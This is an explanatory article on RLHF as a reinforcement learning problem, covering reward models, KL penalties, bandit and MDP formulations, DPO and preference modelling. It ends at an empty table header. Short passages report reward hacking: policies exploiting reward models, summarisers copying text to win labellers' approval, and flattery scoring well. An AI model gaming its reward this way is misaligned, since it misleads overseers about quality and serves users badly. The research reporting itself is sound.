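# Fine-tuning language models from human feedback as a reinforcement learning problem

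## From predicting text to learning from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it produces. People read two or more responses to the same request and pick the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each response a score. The language model then repeatedly writes responses and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through some form of this training.

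The method's name places it within reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, so its terms need some translation for a program that writes text. The program is called a policy, the text it writes is its action, and the score is its reward. Researchers disagree about how much of reinforcement learning still applies in this setting, and about whether the training needs it at all.

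### Language models and imitation

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and from the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the text so far is "The meeting is on", and the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.3 and then a full stop a probability of 0.5, the ending "Tuesday." has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. To write, the program draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The text it starts from is the prompt, and the text it adds is the response. One prompt can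 lead to many responses, and fine-tuning changes their probabilities.

Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This loss is large when the model assigns a low probability to the token that comes next. Pretraining makes the model good at continuing documents, which is different from answering people. For example, the model may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

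The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model continues training on these examples with the same loss. This loss penalizes every departure from the example, regardless of how much the departure matters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it treats an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym as errors of the same kind. It also trains the model to imitate the bad examples in the set along with the good ones. When the model then generates text, it builds on its own earlier tokens, which can drift away from anything in the examples. OpenAI, where the team worked, concluded in its public account of the project that "usually, we don't want our models to imitate humans".

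### Why comparisons

The alternative is to let the model write and ask people to judge the result. This helps most where people can recognise good work but cannot produce it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip by controlling the joints of an oddly shaped robot, but a contractor given a couple of sentences of instruction can say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. Their contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

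Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare texts rather than mark them out of ten. They had tried asking for numbers early on and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores would have been.

Comparisons are easier to give, but people still disagree about them. The researchers on the Stiennon project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons between summaries, when chance agreement would be about 50%. The project also did not settle whether comparisons are the better use of money. OpenAI acknowledged that, because of the cost, it had not trained a model on high-quality written examples collected with a similar budget.

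### A policy with two responses

For example, a model might be given a long email as its prompt and have to summarise it in one sentence. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it can write only two responses. Response A gives the date of the meeting that the email announces, and response B mentions only that there will be a meeting. At the start, the model writes each response half the time.

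That rule, which gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each for this prompt, is the policy, usually written $\pi$. The reward is a number that rates the policy's response, say 1 for A and 0 for B. An episode is one round in which the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and receives a reward. The next episode starts afresh with another prompt. OpenAI's summarisation training ran for a million such episodes, each with one text, one summary and one score. Training makes the better-rewarded response more probable. After a while the policy might write A nine times in ten, which would raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

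Training is on-policy when it uses responses that the current policy has just written, and offline when it uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Suppose a colleague saved a hundred responses at the start, when the policy still wrote B half the time. About fifty of them are B, which the trained policy now seldom writes. With a realistic range of responses, the old set would also lack any that the policy has only since begun to write. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary to Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, notes that people who work on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. By that standard, the hundred saved responses would count as on-policy.

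### Measuring how far the policy has moved

During training, engineers keep a frozen copy of the model they started from, the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved away from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the email example the reference model gives A and B 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With the policy as $P$ and the reference model as $Q$,

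$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order. With the reference model first, the same two distributions have a divergence of 0.511. If the policy stops writing B altogether, the divergence is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ with the policy first and infinite with the reference model first.

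RLHF makes the policy the first argument of the KL divergence, so the sum is an average, over the responses the policy writes, of how much likelier the policy makes them than the reference model does. The divergence therefore rises by only a limited amount when the policy drops a response, but it rises sharply when the policy writes something the reference model would almost never have written. During training, the KL penalty subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the reward.

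In one experiment, in which a small version of GPT-2 continued a passage by 24 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 3,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The average change per token is much smaller, at a third of a nat, which is slightly less than the divergence from changing the probabilities of two options from 50/50 to 90/10.

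### The three-stage recipe

The standard form of the method comes from the work on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three stages.

The first step is SFT. The team used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom it hired to write example responses to prompts. At first the contractors also wrote the prompts, because few people were sending GPT-3 instruction-like prompts yet. Later, most prompts came from users of early InstructGPT versions. The SFT dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.

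The next step was to train a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking saves reading time because a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It was then trained to score the preferred response in each pair higher, using a loss that treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a human prefers one response to the other.

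The third stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy started as the SFT model. It generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty. In this stage, the contractors' judgements influenced the policy only through the reward model. The second and third stages can alternate, with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses each time, but most of the comparisons used responses from the SFT models.

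Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, a result that made the method famous. That comparison measures the effect of the whole training process, because GPT-3 had received none of the human data. The evidence for the third stage in particular is that contractors also preferred the PPO models to models that had stopped after SFT. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the preferences peculiar to its own labellers. Ouyang and colleagues still describe the target only as the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.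 InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks.

### Where the recipe came from

The KL penalty is the oldest part. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained one network to predict the next note of a melody, froze a copy, and used reinforcement learning to improve another network while penalizing it for diverging from the frozen copy. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory. The rewards were hand-written rules of music theory and, in a second application, measures of how drug-like a molecule was, rather than human feedback.

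The learned reward dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the two parts together on a language model, GPT-2, in 2019. For matching a style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the original 86% of the time. Summarising was less of a success. After 60,000 comparisons the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked these summaries better than the ones humans had written, but not better than the first three sentences of the article. The team suspected that labellers were checking for copied text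 as a quick test of accuracy. They also found that it helped summarisation, though not style, to go on collecting comparisons as the policy changed. (They call this "online" as against "offline" data collection. The labels refer to the reward model's data; the policy trained on its own fresh responses in both cases.)

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models, nearly 65,000 comparisons and much closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from length, since labellers tended to favour longer summaries and the models produced them. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model from about 70% to 65%. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method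 from single tasks to whatever users asked.

### The recipe in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, these three stages were the accepted way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Training Overview*, a chapter in the current web edition of the same textbook, Lambert traces the recipes published since then. RLHF makes up a smaller share of them over time.

Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, starts with SFT on about a million examples, most of them generated by other models. Training then continues on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as running a unit test or comparing with a known answer, and needs no model of human preference. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used verifiable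 rewards. The last stage added reward models for general preferences, alongside more reasoning problems, to refine the model.

Several recipes from 2026 add distillation from specialised models. A developer trains a set of experts from the same starting model, each with its own SFT and extensive reinforcement learning in one domain, and then trains a single student to match them all. The student learns on-policy, from text it generates itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes scoring each token the student writes by the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities, with the student's first. Thinking Machines, an AI developer, matched the results of reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Xiaomi documented the version with many teachers in January 2026. Kimi K3 has since used nine teachers, and DeepSeek V4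 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra have each used more than ten.

Practice varies considerably, and Lambert reports that laboratories are far from unanimous about distillation. Most of this information comes from developers who publish their methods. The makers of the most complex models have not released full details, and Lambert says little about ChatGPT and Claude except that they go through many rounds of training.

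## Writing a response as one decision or as many

The email example treated each summary as a single action. A language model writes one token at a time, so a summary can also be treated as a series of decisions. Researchers use both descriptions, often within the same training run. For a single response, both lead to the same best policy, but they differ in what an engineer can compute along the way. They are no longer interchangeable once a user or a tool adds text of its own.

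### The two formulations

The simpler description is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler picks a machine, sees the payout, and the round ends. In the contextual version, the gambler first sees information relevant to the choice.

The other description is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Text generation meets this condition because the state contains everything written so far.

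| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy sees | The prompt $x$ | The text so far, $s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ |
| Action | The whole response $y$ | The next token $y_t$ |
| What happens next | The episode ends | The token joins the text, with certainty: $s_{t+1}=(s_t,y_t)$ |
| Reward | $r(x,y)$ | Zero until the end marker, then $r(x,y)$ |

An MDP usually also has a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. RLHF normally sets it to 1, so that delay costs nothing. The expected reward for a prompt is then the same under both descriptions:

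$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y\Big(\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,r(x,y)$$

The left side is for the bandit and the right side is for the MDP. They are equal because appending a token is deterministic. Any probability distribution over whole responses can also be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so the same policies are available in both settings and the same policy is optimal. The KL penalty preserves this equivalence because the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Discounting would break it by favoring short responses. With $\gamma=0.95$, the reward for a 100-token response would be discounted to only 0.6% of its value at the first token.

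### A three-token response

Suppose the email announces a meeting on Tuesday, and the policy can write only two words and an end marker. Its first word is "Meeting" 60% of the time and "Lunch" 40% of the time. After either word, it writes "Tuesday" or "soon" with equal probability.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting Tuesday | 0.3 | 1 |
| Meeting soon | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lunch Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.5 |
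| Lunch soon | 0.2 | 0 |

For the bandit, the expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the best policy always writes the response in the top row.

In the MDP we work backwards. The policy's expected reward is 0.5 after "Meeting" and 0.25 after "Lunch", so at the start it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, as before. To find the best policy, we first choose the best second word after each first word. "Tuesday" is best both times, with a reward of 1 after "Meeting" and 0.5 after "Lunch", so the best first word is "Meeting".

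### Which word earned the reward

The backward calculation assigned a value to unfinished text, which the bandit formulation does not do. A value function gives the expected reward from each state, and a token's advantage is the amount by which it changes that expectation. In "Meeting Tuesday", the first word raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 1, so their advantages are 0.1 and 0.5. These add up to 0.6, the amount by which the whole response's reward exceeds the initial expected reward.

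Credit assignment is the problem of dividing an outcome among the decisions that led to it. If the policy writes "Meeting soon", the response scores 0.4 below expectation, and a bandit method makes both words less likely. The token-level calculation assigns −0.5 to "soon" but +0.1 to "Meeting". The bandit method gives "Meeting" the same +0.1 on average, because half the responses that begin with it score 0.6 above expectation and the other half score 0.4 below. But it needs more samples for the noise to cancel, and a real response has hundreds of tokens. The token-level calculation, however, depends on a value function, which in practice is a learned estimate whose errors can mislead training.

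InstructGPT mixes the two descriptions, which *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls a contradiction. The reward model judges complete responses, as in a bandit, but PPO, the algorithm that updates the policy, works token by token. Each token receives its own share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's entire score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that Christiano's robot experiments instead treated the reward for a clip as the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. The fitted model could therefore spread the reward over the moments that best explained people's choices.

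### Soft Q-values

A Q-value is the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a particular state and then continuing with a given policy. An optimal soft Q-value also counts the KL penalty, and assumes that the policy continues in the best way that the penalty allows. In Rafailov and colleagues' notation, with $V^*=0$ once the response has ended:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

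$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Here $a$ is a token and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $V^*$ is a "soft" maximum of the Q-values. It approaches the largest Q-value as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, but otherwise the Q-values of other tokens affect it too.

If the starting policy in our example is the reference model and $\beta=1$, then after "Meeting" the soft Q-value of "Tuesday" is $1+\ln 0.5\approx 0.307$ and that of "soon" is $\ln 0.5\approx -0.693$. The soft value of the state is 0.620, so the optimal policy writes "Tuesday" with probability $e^{0.307-0.620}\approx 0.73$. Without the penalty, it would write "Tuesday" every time.

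A language model already does a calculation of this form. Its last layer produces a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward, with its logits as the soft Q-values. This is a mathematical identity, so it holds even for an untrained network, and the reward may be senseless. Adding the same constant to all the logits also changes the supposed Q-values without changing the probabilities.

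The identity becomes useful when training ties the reward to human judgements. The team used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the equations gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right side is the token's advantage. For "Tuesday" it is 1 − 0.620 = 0.380, which matches $\ln(0.731/0.5)$ on the left. Comparing the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's therefore gives a score for every token, even though people compared only whole responses.

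To check whether these scores make sense, the team took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The scores changed at the false words and hardly anywhere else. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a handful of examples from one 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the team asks for a larger study. The data also give reason for caution, because a comparison constrains only the total score of each response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes that a preference model of this kind does not model preferences between partial responses.

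Token scores also allow searching during generation. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step and extends them all. On a DPO-trained model, this amounts to searching for responses with a high reward after the penalty is subtracted. Keeping five partial responses improved the win rate of the summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The bandit description has no partial responses to search, so one can only generate several complete responses and choose among them.

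### Rewards for partial text

People can also judge unfinished work directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares reward models trained on the correctness of each step in a mathematical solution with reward models trained only on the outcome. When used to pick the best of 500 solutions, the step-trained models chose better at every amount of training data. The labels in this comparison came from a larger reward model instead of people, and the models were tested on choosing solutions, which is easier to study than training a policy to write them.

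Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, give a theoretical argument for rewarding individual tokens rather than only whole responses. In their setting, a response has $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$, and its reward is the log-probability that some excellent model gives it. A learner who sees only the total reward for each complete response may have to try all $A^H$ responses, whereas one who sees each token's share can discard an opening, with all its continuations, as soon as the running total falls too low. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under the excellent model, $A^{\min\{\xi+1,H\}}$ trials are enough for the second learner. With two possible tokens, 20 positions and a best response of probability at least 1/8, token rewards reduce the number of trials needed from up to about a million to at most 16.

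The proof assumes the learner sees the true token rewards, which human comparisons do not supply. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from stepwise rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, and extend the result to comparisons. Their method finds step rewards whose sums fit the observed totals.

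The two results are compatible because they assume different things. Zhong's learner starts with no data and cannot infer one response's reward from another's. Jia's learner has a limited family of candidate reward functions, one of them correct, and a dataset that already covers the states and actions a good policy would reach. That coverage is demanding for text, because the state includes the whole response so far and the dataset must therefore cover complete responses. Still, the exponential gap in Zhong's theorem seems to reflect its set-up more than what RLHF loses by asking people about whole responses.

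### What experiments found

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two formulations using PPO. They trained a small GPT-2 to continue film reviews as positively as possible. Their "bandit" setting gave a higher sentiment score than the token-level setting (0.651 against 0.602), but much less natural text. Its perplexity was 41.0 against 33.8, where higher perplexity means that a language model assigns the text lower probability. They took this as evidence for the token-level formulation. However, they simulated the bandit by setting $\gamma=1$ in the same token-by-token algorithm that they ran with $\gamma=0.95$ for the token-level setting, so the experiment only compared discounting with no discounting.

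Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, came closer to isolating the question. They ran two simple algorithms, one treating the response as a single action and the other treating each token as an action with a learned value function. On Reddit summaries the win rates were 70.7% and 70.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. On assistant dialogues they were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another. The team concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. (They add that with certain transitions the MDP reduces to a bandit anyway, which is the root of the charge that this is a degenerate decision process.)

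In these experiments, though, the rewards for individual tokens reflected only their share of the KL penalty, not the quality of the response. Zhong and colleagues added information about quality by training a DPO model and using its token scores as rewards. They then ran PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a small reward model's score added at the end of each response. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the resulting model won 27.0% of comparisons after correction for length, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO also needed about eight times as much data to reach a given level of performance.

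Their most informative test kept the rewards the same and changed only when they arrived. Collecting them at the end of each sentence lowered the win rate to 23.8%, and delaying them all to the end of the response lowered it to 21.1%. Each response's total reward was the same in all three versions, so the best policy was too, and the gain from earlier rewards came from training getting closer to that policy. Splitting a response into tokens seems to help when individual tokens have their own rewards, but it has not shown much benefit when a learned value function divides a single final score among them.

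### Conversations and tools

The formulations so far assume that only the policy writes, but in a conversation the user also writes, and the policy cannot choose what the user says. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) models each turn as one step of an MDP. The state is the transcript, the action is the policy's whole response, and the next state includes the user's reply, which is modeled as random. The reward comes at the end of the conversation. This reduces to the contextual bandit when there is only one turn, but over several turns the policy has to plan for replies it has not seen.

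Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. It could answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater who sees only that turn can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Shani and colleagues therefore compare entire conversations.

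According to Lambert, labellers normally compare candidate responses only for the final turn of a conversation, and the earlier turns serve as a long prompt. When they judge every turn, the conversation continues from the preferred response and each turn becomes a separate training example. Gao and colleagues object that another model wrote the earlier turns, so the policy learns to continue that model's conversations, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes it has made.

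The proposed remedy, REFUEL, picks a random turn in a conversation that the current policy has produced, generates two responses there, and continues both conversations to the end. The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the responses' Q-values, and REFUEL trains the policy on this estimate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way did better in long dialogues than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The larger model also simulated the user, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to conversations with people.

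The same uncertainty affects Shani and colleagues' results, because Gemini supplied the training preferences and Gemini Ultra judged the outcome. They trained a simulated teacher to instruct a simulated student. Gemini Ultra preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations to a single-turn version 55% of the time at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. Training over whole conversations also doesn't fix a flawed reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies trained this way exploited the reward model in some of the same ways as single-turn policies, such as asking several questions in one message.

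Text the policy did not write also undermines the DPO token scores. The derivation by Zhong and colleagues contains a term for the difference between the value expected after the policy's action and the value of what actually followed. This term is zero when only the policy writes. When a user replies, it measures how much better or worse the reply was than expected, and it may not cancel when people compare two conversations.

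Tools add web pages, search results and program output to the state, and they make episodes far longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens, while agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some of the state, such as the contents of a server, may also be invisible. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the action and every attempt succeeds. The logs are then consistent with either action being better in general, so no method that uses only the logs can assign credit correctly. One would have to restore the earlier state and try the other action. An engineer can easily do this with plain text by feeding the opening back to the model, but not with a live website or a person.

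Zhang counts 69 papers on credit assignment for language models between January 2024 and July 2026. Many of the methods for agents assign credit to turns. One method in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) credits an early search for the quality of its results as well as for part of the final outcome. *VETTA* (2026) learns values for turns and tokens together and combines them in one update. Most of this work relies on verifiable rewards, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that evaluations in this area still centre on whether the whole task succeeded. A higher success rate does not establish that the credit went to the right turn.

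## What the reward stands for

In the email example, response A received a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0. In RLHF, however, raters only pick one response over another, and a statistical model of how people choose turns their picks into scores. The standard model is simple, but its assumptions about raters are only partly true.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952 and works much like the rating system for chess players. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, each response has a hidden strength $p>0$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three comparisons in four. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$ gives a score $r$ that can take any value:

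$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula by assuming that a rater perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks whichever response looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail, the probability that the rater picks one response over the other is exactly the one above. The size of the raters' errors therefore sets the unit of the score.

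To fit the scores, training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose for prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the other one. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 choose A. If A's score is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31 for each person who chose A and 1.31 for each who chose B, an average of 0.58. A gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of 3 gives 0.86, so training settles near 1. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes, and something else has to stop the scores from growing.

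If the model is right, the gap between two responses' scores should predict how often people choose each one. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a test of this on comparisons held out from training. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness predicted the rates very well, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

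A score that predicts raters' preferences well may still not be the right thing to maximise. Anthropic's team saw "no good reason" to use it directly as the reward, except that earlier projects had done so, and suspected that a heavier penalty for bad responses might work better. A higher average score also doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20, in which Bradley–Terry describes the raters perfectly. A policy that writes the worst response two times in three and the best one otherwise averages 0.73. A policy that always writes the middle response averages only 0.69, yet raters would prefer its response 50.5% of the time. If any policy is allowed, maximising the average score and maximising the win rate both lead to the best response, but they can favour different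 policies when something like the KL penalty limits the choice.

### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If we add 5 to the score of every summary of one email, every predicted choice stays the same. In general, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit the data equally well for any function $c$ of the prompt, so we cannot learn from these comparisons whether a summary that scores 3 is better than a poem that scores 2. Zeng and colleagues note that no unique reward fits the data best until someone fixes the score of one reference response.

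Developers usually fix only the overall average of the scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all the scores by the same amount so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A single shift doesn't change the offsets between prompts, which depend on how training happened to go. These offsets do no harm when the policy chooses among responses to one prompt, but they make a higher average reward on poems than on emails meaningless by itself.

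The data fix the scale of the reward, since doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. But the gap between two scores measures how reliably raters choose one response over the other, which may differ greatly from how much better it is. A missing full stop that every rater notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half of them overlook.

### Two gaps between score and quality

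A reward model can mispredict what raters would choose. Separately, raters can choose a response that serves the user badly.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how well their reward models predicted human preferences. Their larger model, trained on Reddit summaries, matched labellers' choices in 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward models' accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

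Reward models make larger errors on text unlike their training data. One of Anthropic's test questions was about how US presidential elections work. A polished answer gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538, and the reward model scored it far above a reply that admitted not knowing. People had written both answers, but the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

The summariser trained by Ziegler and colleagues illustrates the second problem. They instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying did make its summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on written examples.

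Labellers preferred the copies to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but accuracy does not explain this preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the human-written summaries were also accurate, and better at conveying the overall message. The reward model had learned its labellers' preferences well enough for the policy to produce summaries they preferred. The team suspected that the labellers were using copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, more comparisons from them would only have trained the reward model to reproduce that shortcut more precisely.

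Anthropic saw something similar. It had told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work.

For the 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI paid labellers by the hour, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This process brings the labels closer to the researchers' idea of quality, which may still differ from the users'. OpenAI acknowledged that the method can be used to optimise for a behaviour once someone has defined it, but not to decide what that behaviour should be. Any gap between the labels and what researchers or users want matters more once training pushes the score upward, because the policy then finds responses that score well for the wrong reasons, such as flattery.

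### One scale

The idea that a number can stand for preferences comes from economics. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which lets a designer represent preferences as expected value if the preferences meet certain conditions. Two basic conditions are that a person can compare any two options (completeness) and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). RLHF also assumes that different people's choices can be measured on one scale.

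Completeness partly results from how developers collect the data. Anthropic's interface let people indicate how strongly they preferred one response over another. The team dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight. Its reward model was therefore trained without the near-ties and without any information about which preferences were strong.

When people compare outputs, they often have to trade one quality against another. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers could have a clear view of whether a summary was accurate or grammatical and still struggle to choose between two summaries with different faults. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of comparisons when asked only about helpfulness, 66.5% when asked only about safety, and 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. We would expect this result if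 people weigh helpfulness and safety differently, though a narrower question may simply be easier. If raters judge the two separately, the developer has to make the trade-off instead, by setting the balance during training.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured what happens when one score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Anthropic's public dataset, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness data did so only 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training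 on both gave a rate of 25.1%, and the model judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on the helpfulness data alone.

### Consistent raters

Raters disagree a good deal in all the early projects, including InstructGPT.

| Project | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
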